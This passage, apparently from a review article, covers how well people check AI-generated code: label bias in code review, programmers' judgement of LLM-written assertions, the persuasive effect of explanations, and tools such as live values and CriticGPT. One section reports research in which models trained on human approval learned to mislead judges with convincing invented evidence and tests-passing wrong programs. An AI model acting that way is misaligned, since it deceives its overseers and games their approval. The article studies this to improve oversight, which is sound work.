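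A small flaw in the experiment affects only the seniority result. The Level 1 engineers were always called Reese and Skylar, and the Principal engineers were always called Leslie and Pat. If participants reacted to the names, perhaps because Leslie and Pat sound older, that reaction would look like an effect of the title. The title is still the more likely cause. The AI label does not have this problem because the researchers assigned it at random within each pair.

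Butler and colleagues also estimated how much this bias might matter in everyday work. In an earlier study of more than two million code reviews at Google, the odds of strong pushback were 62% lower for senior engineers than for junior ones, a difference of about 0.534 when converted to the same scale as the Microsoft ratings. The bias against identical code was 0.178, so it could account for about a third of that gap, and real differences in the code or the tasks for the rest. But the calculation equates a survey rating with conflict in a real review, and the researchers present it only as a rough indication.

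### Ratings and bug detection

The security result needs particular caution. None of the four pieces of code handled passwords, databases or network connections. One registered players for a board game, and another added numbers digit by digit. Reviewers had little security to assess, so their ratings probably reflected a general impression of the code or its author. The result is therefore better evidence that a junior title lowers this impression than that it makes reviewers look harder for vulnerabilities. Security was also one of many separate ratings, and its p-value of 0.026 would not be significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

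The experiment did not measure whether anyone found the seeded bugs. Participants could comment on individual lines, but the researchers analysed only the number of comments, which neither the AI label nor the author's title affected. A comment identifying the mistake in the box function would count the same as a complaint about a variable name.

Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on code with seeded bugs. The researchers then required at least one comment from later participants, a rule that covered 45% of the reviews. The empty reviews suggest that some of these reviews were less thorough than a review at work would be, although participants may have noticed problems without reporting them, since writing a comment takes effort and nobody was going to fix the code.

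An AI label could also affect how many bugs reviewers find without affecting their ratings. A reviewer might read labelled code more carefully, find an extra bug and still call the code "mediocre". The Microsoft result therefore doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues, whose informed participants repaired more bugs, or Khojah and colleagues, whose reviewers spent longer on labelled code. The experiment by Singh and colleagues is more relevant to whether faults get through review, because a wrong decision in that experiment meant accepting wrong code.

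### Whether participants noticed the label

Butler and colleagues searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI, but did not ask participants whether they had noticed the AI label. AI was mentioned in 28 of 238 responses about code with the label and 7 of 236 responses about the other code. Some participants clearly noticed the label, but it is impossible to tell how many.

The number of participants who noticed the label matters because those who missed it couldn't react to it. If half missed it, the average effect would be half the effect on those who saw it. The interval for the average effect extends to a penalty of 0.13, so in that case the penalty among those who noticed could be as large as 0.26. That is close to the penalty of about 0.28, on the same scale, that the researchers say their experiment rules out.

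Participants' answers about the author's level are another reason to doubt that they absorbed everything on the screen. They had to name the level after each review, and only 48.1% of answers matched the title shown. Their ratings of the code's quality correlated much more strongly with the level they named (0.414) than with the title shown (0.085). Butler and colleagues think that people took the question as a request to judge the author's ability, as one engineer in a pilot had. Some may also have forgotten or never noticed the title, in which case its effect on those who did notice was larger than the average.

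### Earlier reports of a penalty

Evidence for the penalty that Butler and colleagues had expected to find comes mainly from a study at a large Chinese technology company. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate Python code that they were told another engineer had written with or without AI. The code was identical, but participants rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI.

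Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that the competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. The drop was 0.83 points for female engineers and 0.41 for male engineers. The rating of the work itself hardly changed, with averages of 7.02 and 6.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.265).

The results of this study and the Microsoft experiment differ on whether using AI damages an engineer's reputation, but neither found that an AI label makes the code look worse. The finding about the code is more important for whether reviewers catch faults, because a reviewer may think less of a colleague for using AI and still judge the code fairly.

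Huang and colleagues are the other main source for the idea of a penalty, but their evidence is weaker than later citations suggest. Their students accepted pull requests with a machine label almost as often as those credited to men. Participants also lay in a brain scanner and had only 25 seconds for each pull request, which changed fewer than three lines on average. The "machine" was an automated repair tool that predated language models.

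Another early experiment, by Bertram and colleagues, found partly the opposite. Its student participants said they would be more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

| | Reviewers | What the label described | Effect on rating of author | Effect on rating of code | Effect on decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 36 students with complete scans | Patch by a repair tool | Not measured | Not measured | Little or none compared with men; lower acceptance than for women |
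| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | Engineer who used AI | 9% lower | None detected | Not measured |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Fix by an AI | Not measured | Not measured | None detected |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Engineer who used AI | None detected | None detected | Not measured |

### Whether familiarity explains the difference

Butler and colleagues think the penalty disappears where using AI is normal. At the Chinese company, only 41% of engineers had tried its coding assistant after a year. According to Çıtak, reviewers who had not adopted the assistant rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted it did not rate them significantly lower. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code and 81.2% used it for code review.

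These figures are consistent with each other. If only non-users penalise AI use, by 0.90 points, the average penalty is 0.90 times their share of the reviewers. With 2.2% non-users, as at Microsoft, it would be about 0.02 points on an 11-point scale, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

But using AI may not be what removes the penalty. Engineers at the Chinese company chose whether to use the assistant, and those who already thought well of AI were probably more likely to try it. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, mostly outside programming, in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use. This loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

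The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to familiarity. The Microsoft participants worked for a company that sells AI coding tools and knew it was running the study, so some may have hesitated to rate a colleague lower for using AI. Each of them also saw two authors who had used AI and two who had not, while each participant in the Chinese study saw only one version. Seeing both made it easier to guess the study's purpose and correct for any prejudice. Familiarity is a good explanation for the difference, but nobody has tested it directly, for example by giving randomly chosen engineers an AI assistant and measuring their attitudes a few months later.

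Butler and colleagues' second explanation, mainly for the contrast with the repair-tool experiment, is that the AI played a different role. Their label named a human author who had used AI as a tool, so a person remained responsible for the code. A pull request from a coding agent may have no such author. Several agents now add a standard line to their changes naming themselves as co-author, and reviewers may react differently to that.

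Surveys suggest that developers trust AI-generated code less than human-written code, or at least think they do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of AI-authored pull requests. About 65% said they initially trusted these less than human-authored ones. If they had unresolved doubts, 43.9% would block approval of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed. This held for all eight types of change in the survey, and people with more code review experience were no less wary.

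These answers count against the simplest version of the familiarity explanation, because the people in the first survey had encountered AI-authored pull requests in their own work and still trusted them less. However, people who say they are more careful may not be. Both surveys also asked people to compare human and AI authors directly, which encourages them to report a difference.

Lower trust in AI-authored code may be justified in a real project, where the label can carry information about quality. For example, if a team's agents often misunderstand its older code, a reviewer has good reason to check the agents' changes more closely. In an experiment with identical code, the label carries no such information, so the ideal reviewer would ignore it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing where code came from at the point of review, but notes that a label doesn't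 establish that the code is defective or verify anything by itself. It advises comparing equivalent reviews with and without the label, using a team's actual tools and workload. To be useful, such a comparison would have to count the faults that reviewers find, which the surveys and the Microsoft experiment did not do.

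## Judging machine-written assertions and explanations

Some researchers hope that developers will review AI-generated statements about what code does instead of reviewing every line. This works only if developers can tell correct statements from incorrect ones. In a July 2026 experiment, 86 programmers recognised 74% of correct statements but only 49% of incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. Another experiment that month found that explanations made people trust an AI reviewer more.

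### What an assertion is

An assertion is a condition that must be true when a program reaches it. If the condition is false, the program stops with an error. Here two assertions check the result of sorting a list:

```python
result = sorted(numbers)
assert len(result) == len(numbers)
assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

A postcondition is an assertion about a function's result. For a sorting function, one postcondition might require the sorted list to be as long as the original, and another might require each item to be no larger than the next.

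An assertion is incorrect if it rejects a correct result. For example, if the last line used `<` instead of `<=`, it would fail on any list with a repeated number. An assertion is incomplete if it accepts a wrong result. The two above are correct but incomplete, because a broken function that turned `[3, 1, 2]` into `[0, 0, 0]` would satisfy both.

To judge an assertion, a person has to work out what the function returns for every valid input, including edge cases such as repeated values, and whether the condition always holds. The task therefore tests whether people understand the code, and it has a definite answer because a single counterexample proves an assertion incorrect.

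Assertions can also resolve ambiguities in plain English. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or removing every copy. A postcondition can specify the second meaning by requiring that each returned number occur exactly once in the original list.

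### The experiment with 86 programmers

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited Python programmers through US universities and software companies. About two thirds were professional developers. An online survey assigned each participant ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and a postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants assumed the function was correct, judged whether the postcondition was correct, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

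There were 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition. One function, `common`, returns the items that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. In its two postconditions, `ret` is the returned list:

```python
# Correct
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# Incorrect
assert ret == sorted([v for v in l1 if v in l2 and ret.count(v) == 1])
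```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. But the incorrect postcondition takes both 1s from the first list, so it compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and fails. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. These percentages are rough, because only about 14 people judged each postcondition. For a function called `match_parens`, the pattern was reversed: 82% recognised that the incorrect postcondition was wrong, and 18% accepted the correct one.

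Across all the functions, the results were:

| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rightly | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Average time when judged rightly | 103 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Average time when judged wrongly | 108 seconds | 97 seconds |

Participants had 2.94 times the odds of judging an assertion correctly when it was correct than when it was incorrect (p < 0.001). Their average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly, so confidence was not a useful sign of a mistake.

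The gap between 74% and 49% partly reflects the reviewers' tendency to accept assertions. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate this tendency from the ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. By that calculation, equally able reviewers with no preference for accepting would judge about 62% of each kind correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Making the actual reviewers more suspicious would mostly lead them to accept fewer incorrect assertions but reject more correct ones.

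Kaufman and Murali designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the gap only in an early analysis, but the gap is so large that it is unlikely to be a fluke. The absolute rates generalize less well, because the researchers left out trivial and very long assertions. They found no evidence that experience, Python skill or use of AI tools predicted accuracy.

Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described the function. For correct postconditions, these ratings rose with an independent measure of how many bugs the postcondition could catch. Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation was only 0.18. Completeness matters because a correct postcondition can still miss bugs. The correct one for `common`, for example, would accept a function that always returned an empty list.

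### How programmers reached their judgements

In a follow-up study, ten other programmers, seven of them professionals, talked through their reasoning on five of the functions. The researchers chose the three with the largest gap between correct and incorrect assertions in the main experiment and the two with the smallest.

In 31 of the 50 judgements, participants first read the English description or comment and then looked at the code to confirm what they expected. Many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well when a requirement is missing; for example, several people noticed that an assertion never checked whether its inputs were integers. It works less well on the incorrect postcondition for `common`, which seems to contain a clause for every requirement but combines them wrongly.

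When participants thought an assertion was wrong, they often worked through an example that would make it fail, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. This may explain why people in the main experiment took longer when they caught an incorrect assertion, so the timings aren't evidence that slower reviewers find more errors.

Participants relied on intuition in 12 judgements and got seven of those wrong. Overall, they judged 39 of the 50 assertions (78%) correctly, whereas people in the main experiment scored below 60% on the same functions. Explaining their reasoning aloud may have helped. But the two groups were made up of different people, and everyone who reasoned aloud had accurate comments to read.

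### Errors left after review

Suppose that an AI system writes 100 assertions and 80 are correct. A reviewer with the average rates from the main experiment would accept about 59 of the correct ones (80 × 0.739) and 10 of the incorrect ones (20 × 0.51). About 15% of the accepted assertions (10 of 69) would be incorrect, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewer would also reject about 31 assertions, 21 of them correct.

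With these rates, review multiplies the odds that an assertion is wrong by 0.51 ÷ 0.739, or about 0.69, whatever the starting share. If 5% of assertions were wrong before review, about 3.5% of the accepted ones would be wrong. A second reviewer with the same rates would reduce the 15% to about 11%, but only if the two reviewers made their mistakes independently. The result for `common` suggests that their mistakes wouldn't be independent, since nearly everyone missed the same fault.

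Half the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, so the rates may also be different outside it. Reviewers who rarely see an incorrect assertion might accept assertions even more readily. On the other hand, a developer at work can run the code, and the incorrect postcondition for `common` would fail on any test that put a shared item in the first list twice. Incomplete assertions are harder to catch this way because they raise no error when they miss a bug.

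### What the comments did

Each postcondition appeared either alone or with one of four kinds of comment, most of which a model had written. For the correct postcondition of `common`, they were roughly as follows:

| Kind of comment | What it told the reader | Average time, all functions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The returned items are in both lists, sorted and unique | 115 seconds |
| Over-specified | The same, but each item also appears exactly once in both lists | 110 seconds |
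| Under-specified | The returned items are in both lists and sorted | 112 seconds |
| Incorrect | The result contains every item the lists share | 105 seconds |
| None | | 94 seconds |

Kaufman and Murali predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment. This null result is weak because each condition had only about 144 judgements. The margin of error for a difference between two conditions is at least 11 percentage points, so a good comment could still help noticeably.

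Accuracy was lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones, at about 54% versus 67% (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). Participants were more confident with under-specified comments than with none (4.25 versus 3.99, p = 0.005).

The abstract combines these two findings into a claim about "low-quality explanations" that is too broad. The paper reports both effects only for under-specified comments, which lowered accuracy compared with exact comments and raised confidence compared with no comments. The accuracy result would also not stay statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, so the evidence that these comments raise confidence is stronger than the evidence that they lower accuracy.

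An under-specified comment could mislead because everything in it may be true. Suppose a comment on the incorrect postcondition for `common` mentioned only that the result is sorted and comes from both lists. A reader who compared the comment with the function's description would find that the two agree, and might never examine the clause about counting, where the fault is. The follow-up study used only exact comments, so it can't test this explanation.

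In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025), marketing and sales professionals also had trouble spotting omissions when they checked plain-English accounts of AI data analyses for flaws. They flagged explicit mistakes more often than missing elements, even though the researchers had warned them about errors and offered bonuses for finding them.

### Explanations in AI-assisted code review

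A tool that reviews code can also explain its advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to accept or reject nine pull requests from an open-source collection of Python algorithms. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each. The participants came from an online recruitment site and included 16 software developers, eight students and people in other jobs.

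Everyone reviewed three pull requests at each of three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, they saw only "accept" or "reject". At the middle level, they also saw a list of reasons that averaged 320 words. At the highest level, the tool also highlighted relevant code and showed a detailed explanation when the participant hovered over it. These extra explanations averaged 473 words per pull request.

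| What participants saw | Trust (out of 5) | Decisions that matched the AI's | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (67%) | 164 seconds |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89%) | 148 seconds |
| Recommendation, reasons and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77%) | 166 seconds |

After correction for multiple comparisons, trust was significantly higher at the highest level than at the lowest, and agreement was significantly higher at the middle level than at the lowest. No other differences in trust or agreement were significant, nor were any differences in time.

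Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations encourage scrutiny, which would explain why agreement was lower at the highest level of detail (77%) than at the middle level (89%). All the written responses that expressed disagreement with the AI's reasoning, or uncertainty about it, came from the highest level. One participant noticed that the AI's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation, and overruled the recommendation. But the difference in agreement could be due to chance.

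The experiment also can't show whether the scrutiny was useful, because the AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so every disagreement counted as a mistake. Gao and colleagues propose a further experiment that would include some bad advice. A programming error paired some pull requests with certain levels of explanation more often than with others, so part of the difference between levels may come from the code in the pull requests.

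The timings suggest that many participants didn't read everything. At a typical 240 words a minute, reading the reasons and detailed explanations would take more than three minutes, longer than the average participant spent on the whole review. Reading the reasons alone would take about 80 seconds, leaving participants at the middle level about 70 seconds for the code. People who saw only a recommendation could spend almost all of their 164 seconds on the code. Explanations may therefore have replaced some reading of the code.

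Participants also had to give a reason for each decision. More than half the reasons concerned maintainability, most often readability, and correctness was another common reason. Only 3.4% mentioned the AI, and none did when it had offered no explanation. Yet agreement with the AI rose by 22 points when it gave an explanation, so people's stated reasons don't reliably show how much it influenced them. Some may have adopted its arguments as their own, since readability and correctness were among the points the AI raised.

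### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

Explanations can cause overconfidence. In the Stanford experiment, people with an assistant were more confident than people without one, but the experiment couldn't show which feature of the assistant was responsible. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanations directly. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers that were right half the time, and randomly chose which answers included an explanation.

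Without links to sources, explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with incorrect answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with incorrect answers was high because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Average confidence rose by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the answer was correct and by 0.55 when it was incorrect. The questions were about general knowledge, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had also found across three datasets that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

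Comments seem to persuade programmers too. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) analysed data from 173 people who attempted a JavaScript problem alone, then saw a ChatGPT solution and could revise their own. Their final code was significantly more similar to ChatGPT's if the solution they saw had comments (p = 0.027), and expertise made no detectable difference. The solutions were all correct, so adopting them was reasonable. Comments on faulty code could be just as persuasive, but the experiment can't show whether people would notice the fault.

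Readers can see effort and fluency in an explanation at a glance, but checking whether it is true takes work. A model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so fluency is a poor sign of correctness. People may also take the presence of an explanation as evidence that the answer is justified.

Training a model to win human approval can make its errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to earn approval from stand-ins for human judges. On a reading-comprehension task where the model had to argue for its answer, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before one form of this training and 65% afterwards. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing, but its answers were hardly more accurate.

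The same happened with programs, where the training rewarded a model for passing two simple tests. Ten students, who could run the code, accepted 30% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 48% of those it wrote afterwards. These models are obsolete and current training methods differ, so the percentages don't apply to current models. The incentive remains wherever developers train a model on approval from people who can't fully check its work.

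### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person check the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. If it also draws the route, anyone can check whether the route crosses a wall. If it instead lists the features of the maze that influenced its answer, the person still has to solve the maze or trust the system.

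Fok lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Three of the other 24 also showed such a gain, but in those three, people working with the AI did as well without the explanation. This pattern depends on judgements, made after the results were known, about which explanations allowed checking.

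Checking also has to be easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations did not lead people to accept fewer wrong answers in easy mazes, but they did in hard ones, where following a marked route was much less work than finding one. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or a right answer paid more.

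This may be why the comments on assertions helped so little. When a comment restates an assertion in English, the reader still has to work out what the assertion requires, and then has to compare the comment with it too. A concrete example would be easier to check. For the faulty postcondition of `common`, it could give the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the correct result `[1]`, and the result `[1, 1]` that the assertion requires.

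Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested a tool with 15 programmers. Before seeing any code, users answer questions about specific cases, such as whether a function that looks for two words joined by an underscore should accept `aa_bb_cc`. The tool then discards programs that conflict with the answers. Participants who used it were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly and reported less mental effort. The questions are easy to answer because they concern what the user wants, but they protect only against faults that the chosen cases expose.

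Prose can help too, if something other than the model's fluency backs it up. *Viverra* (2026) describes a tool that adds plain-English notes to C programs, but only after software has proved the corresponding assertions. Online workers answered ten multiple-choice questions about programs with or without the notes. With the notes, they were more accurate on eight of the questions and took less time overall. The test favoured the notes because the researchers based each question on a proved assertion, so a note could nearly give the answer. A proof also guarantees only that the code does what the note describes, so the reviewer still has to decide whether the program should do that.

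## Tools meant to help people find faults

Tools can also help people check code without explaining it in words. In small experiments, highlighting doubtful parts of the code helped only when it marked what other programmers had changed, and showing the values that the code computes as it runs probably prevented some mistakes. Professional developers who started from an AI system's review of the code did not find more of the faults that mattered, because they mostly worked through its list of possible faults and added little. The AI reviewer was much weaker than current ones, but people may still use a better one in the same way.

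### Highlighting doubtful code

A language model writes code in tokens, which are words, symbols or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A code editor could highlight the least probable tokens, much as a spellchecker underlines unfamiliar words. But an improbable token isn't necessarily wrong. When a model names a new variable, it can choose from many reasonable names, so each has a low probability. The model can also give a high probability to a mistake.

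*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of highlighting with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. The 30 participants worked at a large US technology company, and half had written Python for more than five years. Each did three tasks of up to ten minutes, starting from faulty code written by an OpenAI model of the same generation as the one in the Stanford experiment. They did one task with no highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text.

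The researchers identified the likely edits by having nine other programmers correct the same code beforehand, six for each task. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it.

In one task, the code had to write a number in base 7, but it added an extra 0 to every answer. For 10, it gave 130 instead of 13. Highlighting likely edits marked only the faulty 0, while highlighting improbable tokens marked correct words such as `if`, `else` and `return`.

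| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | | 26% | 65% |

Highlighting likely edits saved about a minute compared with highlighting improbable tokens (p = 0.003), and about 40 seconds compared with no highlights (p = 0.066). The time limit probably reduced the measured time savings. Participants also added significantly fewer characters with likely edits highlighted than with no highlights (p = 0.010). The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145).

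Even without highlights, people changed about 47% of the tokens that the researchers had identified as likely edits. Highlighting these tokens raised the share to about 65%, while highlighting improbable tokens raised the share that people changed only from 23% to 26%.

Other programmers had already corrected the same code, so the highlights showed almost exactly where it needed editing. The experiment therefore shows how much very good highlighting could help. A tool that had to predict edits in new code would do worse. Many of the highlights were also in one program that contained syntax from another language, so Python would give an error as soon as anyone ran it.

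Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a more general tool on records of programmers' edits. Such a tool would probably be bad at finding vulnerabilities, because it would learn to mark the code that programmers usually change. If it were trained on edits by the developers who used the deliberately insecure assistant, it would leave the vulnerable database query unmarked, and a reviewer might therefore assume the line was safe.

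The base 7 task had a milder version of this problem. Deleting the highlighted 0 was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed in one edge case. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight missed the edge case, compared with two of the 11 who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlight made people stop looking.

### Showing values as the code runs

Programmers can also check code by running it. In an ordinary editor, they have to decide which values to look at, add commands to print them, and repeat this for each AI suggestion. A live programming editor runs the code continuously and shows the values beside each line.

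*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 17 people, mostly students. Eight used an editor that showed live values, and nine had to run the code themselves. In the two main tasks, everyone saw the same five AI suggestions and had ten minutes to produce a solution.

One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was fully correct. This simplified code has a similar fault to some of them:

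```python
def most_common_pair(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    return max(counts, key=counts.get)
```

For the text `tatagag`, the function returns `ta`, which looks plausible. But the value of `counts` shows that `ta` and `ag` both occur twice, so the answer should be `ag`. Somebody who sees only the final result could easily miss the tie.

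The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, using the Python library pandas. Two of the five suggestions were correct.

Ferdowsi and colleagues looked for over-reliance, which meant submitting wrong code without recognising the error, and under-reliance, which meant running out of time while still checking the suggestions. They found three cases of over-reliance in the letter task and three of under-reliance in the table task. All six were in the group without live values.

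Neither difference is significant by itself (p = 0.206 for each task). One person failed on both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.03 for this comparison, but the comparison combines two different kinds of failure and was not part of the published analysis. The result is encouraging, but 17 people are too few to say how large the benefit is.

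"Under-reliance" is also a slightly misleading name for what happened. The three people were trying to compare the suggestions by running them, which took too long. They had not rejected correct code out of distrust, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether live values would persuade a suspicious programmer to accept correct code.

In the recordings, five of the eight people who had live values discovered the tie by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person in the other group. Of the three people who missed the fault, one never ran the code, and the other two tested a single suggestion and accepted its output. One of those two chose a suggestion partly because its comments described what it did, but one comment incorrectly described the code as breaking ties alphabetically.

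People with live values also spent less time reading code in the table task. They had the list of suggestions open 14% of the time, compared with 30% for the other group (p = 0.02), and reported less mental effort and frustration. These differences were not significant in the letter task.

Reading the code less could be a problem for security, because live values show only what the code does with the inputs somebody has chosen. They would not reveal SQL injection unless somebody tried a malicious search.

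The programmer also has to know the correct result. In the experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues, people were more prone to mistakes on edge cases when they had to supply the expected output themselves. A wrong answer could make the tool discard every correct program.

### Starting from an automated review

An automated review goes further than highlights or live values by identifying specific problems. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, by Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, tested whether such reviews help professional developers. The 29 participants had programmed for 11 years on average, and the researchers recorded more than 50 hours of their reviews.

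Participants reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had put 48 issues into the 12 programs. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Bugs made up 22% of the issues in Java and 36% of those in Python.

The researchers asked each developer to review three programs under different conditions. Developers reviewed one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that named every seeded issue. The researchers had written this last review themselves but told developers that it was automatic, to simulate a much better tool. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments they received, and add their own. The analysis covers 24 reviews in each condition.

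| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Total time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence (out of 5), average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With the GPT-4 review, developers reported more issues but found no more of the seeded ones. The additional issues were mostly minor, and two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues 1.6 on average on a severity scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the seeded issues. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed was in a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal, which used base 8 instead of base 16.

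GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the seeded issues on average, and developers kept 89% of the issues it raised. If the developers had also found everything they would have found alone, and if they and GPT-4 missed issues independently, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but 50% is still far below it.

This is probably because developers concentrated on the places flagged in the automated review. They commented on 484 different lines in total when they reviewed without help, and on 371 when they started from GPT-4's review. A typical review covered about the same number of lines either way, so people who started from the same automated review tended to comment on the same lines, and a second human reviewer would add less.

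The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit. The estimated effect of the GPT-4 review on the odds of finding a seeded issue was almost exactly zero, but the 95% interval runs from about halving the odds to doubling them. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their study may be underpowered.

Neither kind of automated review saved time. Developers took longer on average with a review than without one, although the differences were not significant. Even when every comment was correct, they had to read it, understand it and check it against the code. Careful reviewers should do this checking, but the complete review contained no false comments, so the experiment can't show whether it would have caught any.

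### A critic that found more than people did

OpenAI researchers had more success with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained specifically to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

To train CriticGPT, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. To make the bugs harder to find, the researchers asked for ones that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the contractors would rate highly.

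For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

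In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each review, judged the resulting reviews substantially more comprehensive than reviews written by people working alone. The reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though people working alone invented the fewest bugs.

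In one of the paper's examples, which uses the Stanford file task, ChatGPT's code again checked only how the path began. CriticGPT generated a warning that symlinks or a directory with a similar name could be used to bypass the check. This single example shows how a tool could supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks, though not how often CriticGPT would find such faults.

OpenAI has described the paper's most quoted number in two different ways. The paper's abstract states that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes the 63% as a preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT. The finding that CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than people does not depend on this number.

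These results can be reconciled with those of Tufano and colleagues, because in both experiments people edited the tool's list more than they extended it. OpenAI's contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but added their own less often. The final review was therefore only about as thorough as the tool's. This helped the contractors, because CriticGPT found more problems than they did, but it didn't help Tufano's developers, because GPT-4 found slightly fewer than they would have found alone.

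The experiments also used different measures. Tufano and colleagues counted the seeded issues that reviewers found, most of which concerned maintainability. McAleese and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked people to rate how comprehensive each review was. Their experiment used short pieces of code without a surrounding project, so its results may not apply to a large pull request.

### How far automated reviewers have improved

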